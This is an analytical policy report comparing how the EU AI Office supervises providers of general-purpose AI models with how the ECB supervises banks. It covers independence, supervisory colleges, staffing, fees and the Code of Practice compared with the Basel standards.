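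After an alert from the scientific panel, the Commission informs the AI Board and can then decide whether to use its formal powers. The panel cannot demand documents from a provider itself and has to ask the Commission to request them. The Commission also chooses the panel's experts, so the panel can check the AI Office only to a limited extent. The panel's best protection against being ignored would be a rule requiring the Commission to answer every alert within, say, 30 days and to publish its reasons if it takes no action.

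Employees of AI companies can also report violations to the AI Office through a confidential whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the Office about the model's provider.

### Could a trade dispute stop a case?

Like the ECB's supervisors, members of the Commission may not take instructions from governments. But the ECB's supervisors have one main goal, the safety of banks, while the Commission also has to protect European exports. The trade commissioner, among others, could lose something if a fine for an American AI company led to tariffs on European cars.

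When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that the EU would face severe consequences (Soares). Shortly before the AI Act's enforcement began in August 2026, researchers and campaign groups asked the Commission to use its new powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

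The Commission's defenders can point to fines that show it does not always give in to pressure. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, Google €2.95 billion that September, and the social network X €120 million in December. All four fines came during or after tense trade talks with the United States, and the 2026 Google fine followed repeated American threats.

But the September 2025 case also shows how pressure can delay enforcement. According to press reports, the Commission postponed the fine after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised concerns, while it was waiting for the United States to lower tariffs on European cars. It announced the fine a few days later. The delay did little harm in a case that had already lasted four years, but even a few days could matter a great deal if the AI Office wanted to restrict a model that was helping criminals attack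 hospitals.

The earlier fines also came from departments with established procedures and, in competition law, decades of court judgments to rely on. The AI Office has neither, so commissioners could more easily tell it that the evidence was not strong enough yet. They might be right, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether trade concerns had influenced the decision.

One solution would be to move the AI Office into an independent agency. Novelli and colleagues prefer to keep some tasks in the Commission and give others to one or more arm's-length agencies. EU case law limits how much discretion an agency can have, but the EU has created a new anti-money-laundering authority that will directly supervise 40 financial firms from 2028 and can fine them. An AI agency therefore seems legally possible, though it would take years to set up.

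There is also an argument for keeping these powers in the Commission. Taking a model used by millions off the market would be a political decision as well as a technical one. Voters can hold commissioners to account indirectly, through Parliament, which can dismiss the whole Commission. An agency might also have less influence than the Commission in a dispute with a foreign government.

The Commission could get part of the benefit much sooner by copying one element of the ECB's procedure. Commissioners could still reject or delay a measure proposed by the AI Office, including for the sake of trade, but they would have to give their reasons in writing, and the Commission would publish them once the case was closed.

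Outside reviews of the AI Office would help too. The Commission must report every three years on the ECB's supervision, including its independence. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission must also evaluate the AI Office by August 2028, but the Office is part of the Commission.

### Supervisory colleges for banks

A supervisory college is a standing group of the authorities that supervise one cross-border bank. The home supervisor, which is responsible for the whole banking group, organises the college. The other members are mainly the host supervisors of the bank's foreign subsidiaries and important branches.

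If a bank operates only in SSM countries, the ECB is its only prudential supervisor, so the bank needs no college of this kind. A college becomes necessary when, for example, an Austrian bank has a subsidiary in Czechia, which is outside the SSM. The ECB then leads the college and the Czech National Bank joins as a host. Authorities from outside the EU can take part if the EBA finds that their confidentiality rules are equivalent to the EU's.

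Much of a college's work is exchanging information and planning inspections. EU law also requires its EU members to try to reach joint decisions on some matters, including the capital requirements of the group and its subsidiaries. For example, if the ECB thinks a Pillar 2 requirement of 2% is enough for a Czech subsidiary with risk-weighted assets of €40 billion, but the Czech National Bank wants 3%, they disagree about €400 million of capital.

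The ECB and the Czech National Bank have four months to agree. During that time, either can refer the dispute to the EBA, which can settle it with a binding decision. If neither does and they still disagree, the ECB decides for the group and the Czech National Bank decides for the subsidiary. However, if the authorities cannot agree within six months on permission to use an internal model across the group, and none of them has gone to the EBA, the home supervisor's decision applies to everyone.

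These rules respond to a weakness in supervisory colleges. Members can cooperate easily while a bank is healthy, but in a crisis each answers to its own taxpayers. In 2008 the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg authorities began by rescuing the bank Fortis together, but within days the Dutch state bought the Dutch parts and the joint plan failed. The EBA's power to settle disputes helps with capital requirements set in normal times, but would probably do less in a crisis like that one.

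### A college for an American AI developer

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based (Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). The EU doesn't need a supervisory college internally, because the AI Office alone supervises these models. But the AI Office has difficulty finding authorities outside the EU with enough power to work with it.

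| Seat | Large US bank | US AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Home authority | Federal Reserve, which can give orders to the whole group | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by agreement with developers |
| EU authority | ECB, for large EU subsidiaries | AI Office, for models on the EU market |
| UK authority | Prudential Regulation Authority, which can give orders to UK subsidiaries | AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with developers |

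In banking, the home supervisor usually knows most about the group and has the most power over it. But for an American AI developer, the EU as host has stronger legal powers than the home authority. By early December 2026, no US federal agency appeared to have powers like those in Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. California comes closest, with a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to state officials, and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A college might therefore need a seat for a state government. This would be unusual, but there is a case for it because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco.

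An international network of AI institutes, launched in 2024 with ten founding members including the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, has already carried out joint tests of models. The AI Office also signed an arrangement with Singapore in 2024 to cooperate on the safety of general-purpose AI. This cooperation can improve testing methods, but it does not produce joint decisions that bind a developer.

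The Commission learned of some of the AI incidents of 2026 from the press. In a supervisory college, an authority that received an incident report could pass it to the others the same day, and the members could send the developer a single set of questions. They would first need a confidentiality agreement, because Model Reports contain sensitive details. A government might also be tempted to use this information to help its own companies or intelligence services, which is a larger concern with AI models than with mortgage data.

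Binding joint decisions are further off. They work for banks inside the EU because the same law binds the ECB, the Czech National Bank and the EBA. Neither a college nor the EBA can overrule the Federal Reserve, so an international AI college would probably have to rely on voluntary agreement too.

Uuk reports that the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the US midterm elections in November 2026, and that Virkkunen is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The civil society groups that urged full enforcement of the Act also support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which cannot compel countries to act and relies on published reviews and pressure from other members. This approach has worked reasonably well for banks, but only because national supervisors had the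 power to carry out what they had agreed.

### An EU parent company or a letter of appointment

The EU can require a foreign bank to put its European business under a company that EU supervisors control, even though it cannot bind the bank's home supervisor. A foreign group with at least two banks or investment firms in the EU must normally put them under a single EU parent company if the group has at least €40 billion of assets there, including those of its branches. The parent has its own capital and directors, and the ECB can inspect it and give it orders without asking the group's home supervisor, such as the Federal Reserve. The United States has a similar rule for large foreign banks.

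The AI Act's equivalent is much lighter. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market. The representative must:

- check that the provider has drawn up the technical documents and met its duties under Article 53 and, for a systemic-risk model, Article 55;
- keep the documents for ten years;
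- give the AI Office information when it asks for it, and cooperate with it;
- resign and tell the AI Office why if it believes that the provider is breaking the Act.

The last duty is surprisingly strict, because it could make a hired representative a source of evidence against its client. But the representative need not own the model, have access to the weights or hold any assets, and it can be a small firm that represents many developers. It may know only what the provider chooses to tell it, and it loses a client's fees if it drops that client, so it has little reason to look for problems.

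A full EU parent company would make less sense for AI than for banks. In banking, it mainly serves to keep capital where European supervisors can reach it in a crisis. An AI developer could set up a well-funded company in Dublin and still train and test its models in California. The large developers also already have European subsidiaries and customers, so the Commission has some assets to pursue if a provider refuses to pay a fine.

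The AI Office would gain more from a rule requiring large foreign providers to have staff in the EU who can read incident logs, answer technical questions within hours and switch off the European service if the Commission orders it. A turnover threshold could exempt small developers, as the €40 billion threshold exempts small foreign banks. The EU would still depend on the developer, or on a future American supervisor, for information about an unreleased model in an American data centre.

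## Staff and budgets

The AI Office has about 145 staff, and roughly half of them work in the two units that enforce the AI Act. The ECB spent €689.8 million on banking supervision in 2025, and national authorities pay for their own supervisors. But the ECB has many more firms to supervise, so the gap in resources per firm is smaller than the gap in total resources.

### Counting the AI Office's staff

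Published staff figures for the AI Office differ mainly because they cover different groups. The European Commission says on its web page that the whole office has more than 125 staff. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in June 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds.

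A Commission official gave Soares a fuller breakdown in July: 145 staff in six units, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Most of the other 73 work on matters such as robotics, AI in health care, and helping businesses adopt AI.

The AI safety unit would evaluate a model. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts its size at 36, so the headline figure excludes the other enforcement unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for both units together. These figures differ slightly from 38 and 72, probably because staff have joined and left. For staff working on systemic-risk models, 38 is a better estimate than 72, because the regulation and compliance unit also deals with the rest of the Act, from chatbot labels to banned AI systems.

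Those 38 people are separate from the 38 new posts that the Commission proposed in the same month. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described the expansion as already under way, but the posts depended on the EU budget for 2027. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2026) estimated about 40 openings for contract staff during 2027 and reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment.

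Some of the new staff will also have new work. In November 2025 the AI Office was planning to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a sandbox for companies, according to *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Omnibus has since given the office many AI systems to supervise as well as the models.

Even with 40 more people, the two enforcement units would have about 112. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate, and that it recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, asked in December 2024 for at least 200 people in the two units.

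By a rough calculation, the unit's 38 people could read every Model Report and still test several models a year. If ten developers each submit four reports a year, and three people spend four weeks on each report, the reading takes 480 person-weeks, or about 11 people working full time. Testing one model thoroughly might take five people three months, which is another 65 person-weeks. Incidents, legal disputes and meetings with providers would take up much of the remaining time. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

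### What the ECB spends

The ECB spent €689.8 million on banking supervision in 2025, of which €659.0 million went to supervising significant institutions and €30.8 million to less significant ones. It has set a ceiling of €706.7 million for 2026.

On-site inspections cost €104.5 million. If that includes the 77 internal-model investigations as well as the 163 inspections, each cost about €435,000 on average. The ECB also spent €37.1 million on outside consultants and €54.2 million on collecting and checking supervisory statistics.

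The AI Office had a total budget of €46.5 million, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations that Transformer reported in 2025. It is unclear what period this covers or how much of it pays for supervision. Even if the office spent all of it in one year, that would be less than half of what the ECB spends on inspections.

The national supervisors in the Joint Supervisory Teams add to the ECB's resources. The AI Office has no equivalent support, because national authorities do not supervise general-purpose models (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026).

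### Staff and spending per firm

An average of 113 significant banks and banking groups paid supervisory fees for 2025, according to the ECB's *How is the annual supervisory fee calculated?* page. The Commission does not appear to have published the number of providers with systemic-risk models, so the table uses an assumed figure of ten.

| | ECB, significant banks | AI Office, systemic-risk providers |
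|---|---:|---:|
| Firms | 113 | 10 |
| Staff | €425.2m ÷ €300,000 × 95.5% ≈ 1,350 | 34 + 38 = 72 |
| Staff per firm | 1,350 ÷ 113 ≈ 12 | 72 ÷ 10 = 7.2 |
| Yearly spending | €659.0m | 72 × €250,000 = €18.0m |
| Spending per firm | €659.0m ÷ 113 ≈ €5.8m | €18.0m ÷ 10 = €1.8m |

The ECB's staff number in the table is an estimate. The ECB spent €425.2 million on supervision, excluding services shared with the rest of the central bank, such as buildings and translation. The estimate assumes that this spending was €300,000 per employee, including travel, technology and consultants, and that 95.5% of the staff work on significant banks, the same as those banks' share of supervisory fees. It could easily be wrong by a few hundred people. The €250,000 for each AI Office employee is also an assumption and covers pay, offices, computing and outside experts.

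On these figures, the ECB spends about three times as much per firm as the AI Office but has less than twice as many staff per firm. The AI safety unit alone has 3.8 people per provider, about a third of the ECB's number per firm. If there are 15 providers instead of ten, the unit has 2.5 people per provider.

The 72 staff also oversee companies outside the stricter tier. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code of Practice, and in August 2026 the AI Office sent requests about training data to more than 30. If the two groups do not overlap, the office must supervise at least 57 providers, with at most 1.3 staff for each.

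The comparison is rough for several reasons. The ECB can spread the cost of its computer systems and specialists over 113 banks, while the AI Office has to build a testing team whether it supervises five providers or 50. The ECB also has tasks that the AI Office lacks, such as approving banks' directors and internal risk models. The ECB has had over a decade to develop its methods. The AI Office is still writing many of its own, so it arguably needs more staff per firm now than it will later.

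### Banks pay for their own supervision

Banks, not taxpayers, fund the ECB's supervision. The ECB recovers its costs from them after closing its accounts for the year, and it collected the fee for 2025 in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Total annual fees* page. The fees came to 0.16% of the banks' administrative expenses and depreciation overall, with 0.19% for significant banks and 0.04% for less significant banks.

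Each bank's fee has a fixed and a variable part. For the fixed part, the ECB divides 10% of the total for each category equally among the banks in it, but significant banks with assets of €10 billion or less pay half the normal amount. For the variable part, it divides the rest according to each bank's total assets and total risk exposure (its risk-weighted assets), giving the two measures equal weight.

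Take the hypothetical bank with €600 billion of risk-weighted assets, and assume that it has total assets of €1,500 billion. Its fee for 2025 would be:

- **Fixed part:** 10% × €659.1 million ÷ 113 = €0.58 million.
- **Amount left for the variable part:** €595.8 million, after the discount for nine smaller banks.
- **The bank's share:** 6.0% of all significant banks' assets and 7.6% of their risk exposure, for an average of 6.8%.
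- **Variable part:** 6.8% × €595.8 million = €40.5 million.
- **Total:** €41.1 million.

A significant bank with €8 billion of assets and €4 billion of risk exposure would pay about €540,000 for supervision. The cost therefore rises with a bank's size and risk, although the small bank pays about twice as much as the large one per euro of risk exposure.

The ECB does not use penalties to reduce its supervisory fees or to fund its supervisors. This is a good rule, because a supervisor that depended on fines for its budget would have a reason to look for offences.

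### Who pays for AI supervision?

The EU budget funds the supervision of AI models, and providers do not appear to pay a fee for it under the AI Act. The AI Office therefore has to compete for posts with everything else the EU pays for. The ECB's Governing Council, by contrast, sets the ECB's own budget and can pass the cost of a new supervisory task on to the banks.

Under Article 43 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission already charges very large online platforms and search engines a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them. The fee depends largely on how many users a service has in the EU. It cannot exceed 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income in the previous year, so a company that made a loss that year pays nothing.

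Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions. The Commission had set its method for counting users in decisions addressed to individual companies. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee and therefore belonged in a delegated act, which the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court did not reject the fee itself, and it kept the decisions in force temporarily so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

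According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI may therefore owe a fee for the supervision of ChatGPT as a search engine, but not for the supervision of the model behind it. Lawmakers included a fee in the Digital Services Act but not in the AI Act, and there is little other reason for the difference.

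A supervisory fee for providers of systemic-risk models would be small relative to their turnover. The 160 supervisors that Pour Demain recommends would cost €40 million a year at €250,000 each, or 0.04% of turnover if the providers had a combined turnover of €100 billion. Turnover would be a better basis for the fee than profit, because a developer can lose money for years while building some of the most capable models in the world.

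The main objection to a fee is that a supervisor might become too friendly with the companies that pay for it. The risk is small if the law sets the formula and companies cannot withhold the money. The US government would probably also complain about a fee, since most of the companies paying it would be American. Funding the AI Office from the EU budget avoids both problems, but its size then depends on budget negotiations every year.

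### Pay and hiring

More money would not solve all of the AI Office's hiring problems. Salaries in its 2025 job advertisements ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at low rates, according to Transformer. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year.

The posts planned for 2027 are in two contract staff grades, the higher of which is Function Group IV. EU Bubble Jobs (2026) lists another Commission vacancy in that grade, in financial management, with basic pay of €4,449 to €6,445 a month, or about €53,000 to €77,000 a year. The EPP Group, a political group in the European Parliament, advertises a job in the same grade, *Expert on Artificial Intelligence*, that pays up to €8,009 a month. Allowances, such as those for moving from another country, can add to these amounts.

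The finance job comes with a three-year contract, which the Commission can renew for up to six years in total. If the AI Office offers the same terms, its specialists will have to leave just as they become experienced, and many will presumably go to the companies they used to supervise.

Uuk told Transformer that hiring takes several months and that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applicants must normally be EU citizens, and there is pressure to balance nationalities. Many European experts also prefer to work in the United States or in cities such as London and Paris. In autumn 2025 the office still had no head for its AI safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate of Oxford University as adviser, about 20 months after the original application deadline, according to the European Commission's announcement.

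National AI authorities are looking for the same specialists. Poland chose to set up a single new AI regulator partly to stop its agencies from competing for them, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*. Central supervision of general-purpose models likewise keeps member states from competing with each other for staff to supervise those models.

The ECB can find specialists much more easily than the AI Office because it can draw on its existing staff. It usually advertises vacancies above entry level internally first, and in 2025 it hired only 22 people from outside for longer-term posts in supervision. It can also train supervisors for new tasks, such as testing banks' cybersecurity. The AI Office is too small and too new to find many of its specialists this way.

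The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit faster. It opened in 2023 with £100 million, and by August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. It can pay more than normal civil service rates and accepts applicants of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the institute has no law to enforce and can spend all its time on research and testing, while the AI Office also needs lawyers who can defend a decision in court. But the EU could copy the institute's approach to technical jobs without its legal status. EU staff rules allow exceptions to the citizenship requirement, and the Commission could use them for a few experienced evaluators. Higher pay would be harder to arrange, since the same pay scales apply across the EU institutions.

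## The Code of Practice and the Basel standards as routes to compliance

Much of the AI Office's work is checking providers against the Code of Practice, which no company has to sign. The Basel standards behind the EU's bank rules also have no legal force of their own, but the EU has made them law for all its banks. By contrast, in July 2026 the EU gave up its power to extend the Code to every provider.

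### How a Basel standard becomes law

The Basel Committee has 45 members, all central banks or bank supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions. No treaty created it, and it decides by consensus. It normally publishes a draft, invites comments and estimates the effect on a sample of banks before the heads of the member authorities endorse the final text. The members commit to adopting the standard, but no court can enforce that commitment.

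The last part of Basel III, agreed in December 2017, has tested that commitment. One of its main reforms limits how far banks can use their own models to reduce their risk-weighted assets. When the limit is fully in force, a bank's total cannot be lower than 72.5% of what the regulators' standard formulas would give.

If the standard formulas give €900 billion for the hypothetical bank with €600 billion of risk-weighted assets, the limit is €652.5 billion, so the bank must add €52.5 billion to its risk-weighted assets. At a total capital demand of 15.9%, that requires about €8.3 billion of extra capital. The Basel Committee's timetable applies the full limit from January 2028. The EU's percentage for that year is 65%, or €585 billion, so the same bank would not need extra capital yet.

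The three jurisdictions have moved at different speeds:

| | Legal form | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A regulation and a directive, both adopted in 2024 | Most of the regulation has applied since January 2025. The EU has postponed the rules on trading risks to January 2027, and the full 72.5% limit starts in 2030. |
| United Kingdom | Rules of the Prudential Regulation Authority | The rules are final, with a start date of January 2027. Banks' own models for trading risks follow a year later. |
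| United States | Joint rules of three federal agencies | The agencies have proposed rules but not adopted them. |

An EU regulation applies directly to banks, while each member state must put a directive into national law. The EU delayed its trading rules twice to avoid holding its banks to stricter requirements than their American competitors. The UK postponed its start date from 2026 to 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. Hesitation in one country can therefore cause delays in others, even though they all agreed to the same text.

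American regulators first planned to raise large banks' capital requirements and now plan to lower them, although both plans were meant to carry out the same international agreement. Their 2023 proposal would have raised the requirements by about 20%, according to an October 2026 report in Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic-language newspaper. The banks persuaded Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Federal Reserve to reconsider. In March 2026 the three agencies dropped that plan and issued new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). These would lower the requirements by about 4.8%.

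Michelle Bowman, who leads the American reform, told Congress in December that the rules were long overdue, more than ten years after agreement on the basic standards (Capital's *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*, in Turkish).

The Basel Committee checks its members' rules through peer review. Teams of supervisors from other jurisdictions compare the local rules with the standard and give one of four grades, which the Committee publishes. In 2014 the EU received the second-lowest, "materially non-compliant". One reason was an exemption for derivatives that banks trade with most non-financial companies. Banks must normally hold capital in case such a contract loses value because the customer's finances get worse. The EU still has the exemption, and the Committee cannot punish it. A government that has decided to favour its own companies may well accept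 the embarrassment of a poor grade.

### How experts drafted the Code

The idea of a code came late in the negotiations on the AI Act. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states had included one in their proposals for general-purpose models. The idea seems to come from a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed untested rules for these models and suggested "mandatory self-regulation" instead. The Act kept some of this odd combination by pairing binding duties with an optional code that explains how to meet them.

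The AI Office organised the drafting but did not do it. It chose 13 unpaid chairs and vice-chairs, most of them specialists in computer science or AI governance, and a majority worked at institutions outside the EU. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They included developers, small businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, and they could comment after each of three drafts:

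- **14 November 2024:** the first draft has 36 pages, with general measures and a list of systemic risks.
- **19 December 2024:** the second has 66 pages and divides the rules into commitments, measures and performance indicators.
- **11 March 2025:** the third has 18 commitments, 16 of them only for systemic-risk models. Large-scale illegal discrimination is no longer among the risks that every signatory must assess.
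- **10 July 2025:** the final version has 12 commitments in three separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Ten are in the safety chapter.

The chairs merged many of the commitments, so the smaller number is a poor measure of how strict the Code is. The change on discrimination was more substantial. Signatories must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to conclude that discrimination is not one of them. The chairs could argue that older models can discriminate too, so the risk may fall outside the Act's definition of systemic risk.

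The final text of the Code appeared more than two months after the legal deadline of 2 May 2025. On 1 August, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission and the AI Board published assessments that found it adequate. The Commission's opinion allowed for later monitoring, evaluation and changes, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The AI Office can update the Code much faster than governments can update Basel. Drafting the Code took less than ten months, from the first meeting in September 2024 to publication. The last part of Basel III took seven years to take effect for EU banks and, after nine, has still not taken effect for American banks.

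### What a signature is worth

Under Article 55, a provider can show that it meets the duties for systemic-risk models by relying on a code of practice, complying with a European harmonised standard, or demonstrating "alternative adequate means of compliance" (as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 53 offers the same options for the duties that apply to providers of all general-purpose models.

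A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A company that complies with one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must assume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Following a code of practice is evidence of compliance but creates no such presumption, so the Commission still has to look at each case.

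Suppose hackers steal a model from a provider that took every security measure in the Code. The provider can point to those measures, but the Commission can still conclude that they were not enough. That conclusion would be harder to reach if a harmonised standard had required the same measures, because the Commission would have to rebut the presumption that the provider's security was adequate.

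No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models, and the Commission does not appear to have requested one. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Code as a bridge until standards arrive. The Act lets providers rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published". The Code may therefore have to serve in place of a standard for years.

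Most of the benefits of signing are practical. The Commission has promised to place more trust in signatories and to concentrate on whether they keep their commitments. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that companies could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. One drawback is that signing gives the AI Office a detailed list of promises to check, although breaking one is not automatically a breach of the Act. To fine a signatory for a missing external evaluation, for example, the Commission would have to show that the provider had failed in its legal duty to evaluate the model or reduce its risks.

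### The power the EU gave up

Until July 2026 the Commission could approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding measure that must involve a committee of member states, and give it "general validity within the Union". The Act did not explain what this meant. The most plausible reading is that providers could have shown compliance only through the Code, whether or not they had signed it. The Commission never used the power.

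The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by implementing act. According to the preamble, the EU should set uniform conditions through such acts only where strictly necessary. The lawmakers did not think they were necessary for codes, which have limited legal effect and bring no presumption of conformity. Providers can rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

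The amendment also transferred that assessment to the Commission from the AI Office and the AI Board, which used to make it together. The Commission takes "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

The new text contains some drafting slips. Article 55 still mentions an "approved" code, although the approval procedure has been removed. The preamble says that providers can rely on codes under Article 54(2), which covers authorised representatives. The lawmakers presumably meant Article 55(2). These slips are unlikely to hurt a signatory, since the intention is clear enough.

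Under Article 56, the Commission can also adopt common rules for all providers if a code is not ready by 2 August 2025 or proves inadequate. The Code was ready in time and the Commission found it adequate, so the Commission would apparently have to declare it inadequate before using this power to make the Code's main requirements binding on a company that has not signed.

This makes the lawmakers' reasoning hard to accept. They removed the power partly because codes have little legal effect, but the power would have given a code more effect. The Commission could have tried out a rule with volunteers and, if it worked, applied it to everyone. The Basel standards follow a similar path when a country adopts them. Removing the power does reduce the risk that the Commission would turn a hastily written text into law without going back to Parliament, but Parliament could instead have asked for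 a vote on the implementing act.

### Who signed and who did not

The European Commission's first list of the Code's signatories had 26 names, according to Kroet (2025). In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including the large American developers named earlier, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Several very small companies were no longer listed. The Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

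xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the Code's copyright rules overreach. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Act expressly lets providers of less advanced models sign up only to the rules for all general-purpose models, but it does not mention xAI's opposite choice. The Commission accepted it anyway. This seems sensible, since the safety chapter covers the most serious risks and refusing the signature would have left the AI Office with fewer commitments to check.

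Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code of Practice. He said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the Act. He has a point about the measures, because Article 55 does not mention external evaluators or reporting deadlines counted in days. But a voluntary code can go further than the law, and a company that objects to one measure can meet the underlying duty another way. His argument about uncertainty is weaker, because without the Code Meta has to work out for itself what "adequate" cybersecurity means and then convince the Commission.

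The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a provider that has not signed the Code could compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. The Code is therefore likely to be the standard for comparison even for companies that reject it. Christoph notes that non-signatories can also expect to receive more requests for information and to have to answer in more detail. The Commission has not named the recipients of the formal requests of August 2026, so it has not said whether Meta was one of them.

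The US government has accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, according to Bertuzzi. This is partly true, because a company that refuses faces closer scrutiny. But every provider has to prove that it obeys the law, and the Commission can reasonably ask more questions when it does not know how a company complies. A large developer can also refuse to sign and keep doing business in Europe, as Meta has done.

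### Opting out as a country or as a company

A country can adopt the Basel standards late, leave parts out or weaken them, but once it has adopted a rule, the banks covered by that rule cannot choose a different one. The AI Act applies the same basic duties to all providers of systemic-risk models in the EU, but each provider can decide whether to follow the Code.

The scope of the Basel standards also varies by jurisdiction. The Committee wrote them for internationally active banks, but the EU also applies them to small domestic banks, with some simplifications. The United States reserves the strictest rules for its largest banks. A small German savings bank can therefore be subject to a Basel rule that does not apply to a mid-sized American bank.

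Uneven adoption does more damage in banking than in AI, even though the Code is optional. If a country lets its banks hold too little capital, a failure there can spread abroad, and foreign supervisors can do little about it beforehand. The AI Office, by contrast, keeps all its formal powers over a developer that refuses to sign the Code. The Code's weakness is that the AI Office has to argue about each company's methods separately, with its limited staff. The Omnibus now requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure.

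### Did industry write its own rules?

Providers had better access to the Code's chairs than anyone else. The AI Office held workshops for providers where they could talk to the chairs directly. Other participants met the chairs in four large online meetings, where only a few could speak, although the chairs were free to hold further meetings with anyone who asked. Large providers also had a less visible form of influence, because the Commission needed enough of them to sign and each could threaten to stay out.

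The AI Office had good reasons to talk to developers separately, because only they have to follow the Code and they know most about how their models work. The chairs did not need developers' consent, and adopted some rules that many participants had opposed. In this respect the drafting was more independent than for the EU's codes of conduct on data protection and online platforms, which the companies concerned or their associations usually write. Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI signed only part of it, which also suggests that developers did not get everything they wanted.

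It is difficult to tell how much influence they had. Nobody took a formal vote on the final text, and the chairs are not allowed to reveal details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees. If a safeguard disappeared between two drafts, the public may not find out who asked for its removal or why the chairs gave in. The AI Office could release the chairs from this duty of confidentiality now that the Code is finished, or at least publish a reason for each major change when it revises the text.

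Banks do not sit on the Basel Committee, but they have influenced its standards too. Under Basel II, agreed in 2004, the Committee let large banks use their own models to calculate their capital requirements for loans, as the industry had wanted. Some of those models greatly underestimated losses in the crisis that followed. The 72.5% limit, agreed 13 years later, partly reverses that decision. In 2013 the Committee also relaxed a planned rule on how much cash and easily sold assets banks must hold, after banks complained about its effect on lending.

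Banks have another chance to influence the rules when each country adopts the standards, and the American case suggests that they gain most at this stage. Some large banks still want further cuts, including to the G-SIB surcharge, but according to Asharq Al-Awsat, most prefer a quick vote that some Democrats on the Federal Reserve's board can support, because a later board would find the outcome harder to reverse. AI developers' influence may prove less durable, since a code can be changed without legislation, but they are also involved after the drafting.

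In January 2026 the Code's signatories began meeting in a task force led by the AI Office to coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*). This should help companies apply the Code consistently. It also gives them a regular say in how the AI Office interprets rules that it will later enforce against them. The Commission publishes the group's members and procedures. If it also published the minutes and invited a few independent evaluators to each meeting, it would be easier to tell whether the companies were asking for clarification or for weaker requirements.

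### The case for rules that can change quickly

Supporters of the Code argue that formal legislation is too slow for AI because tests soon go out of date. If lawmakers had put a test into the Act, providers might still have to run it years later. A mistake in the rules can take a long time to correct once banks have built their businesses around it, as happened with Basel's internal-model rules.

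This is a good argument for keeping test methods out of legislation, but the Code's ability to change quickly is still unproven. The AI Office is expected to review it at least every two years, and no revised version appears to have been published by early December 2026, more than four months after the Hugging Face intrusion. A new version would also probably bind existing signatories only if they accepted it. Some might refuse a much stricter version, and the Commission can no longer bind them anyway by making a code generally valid.

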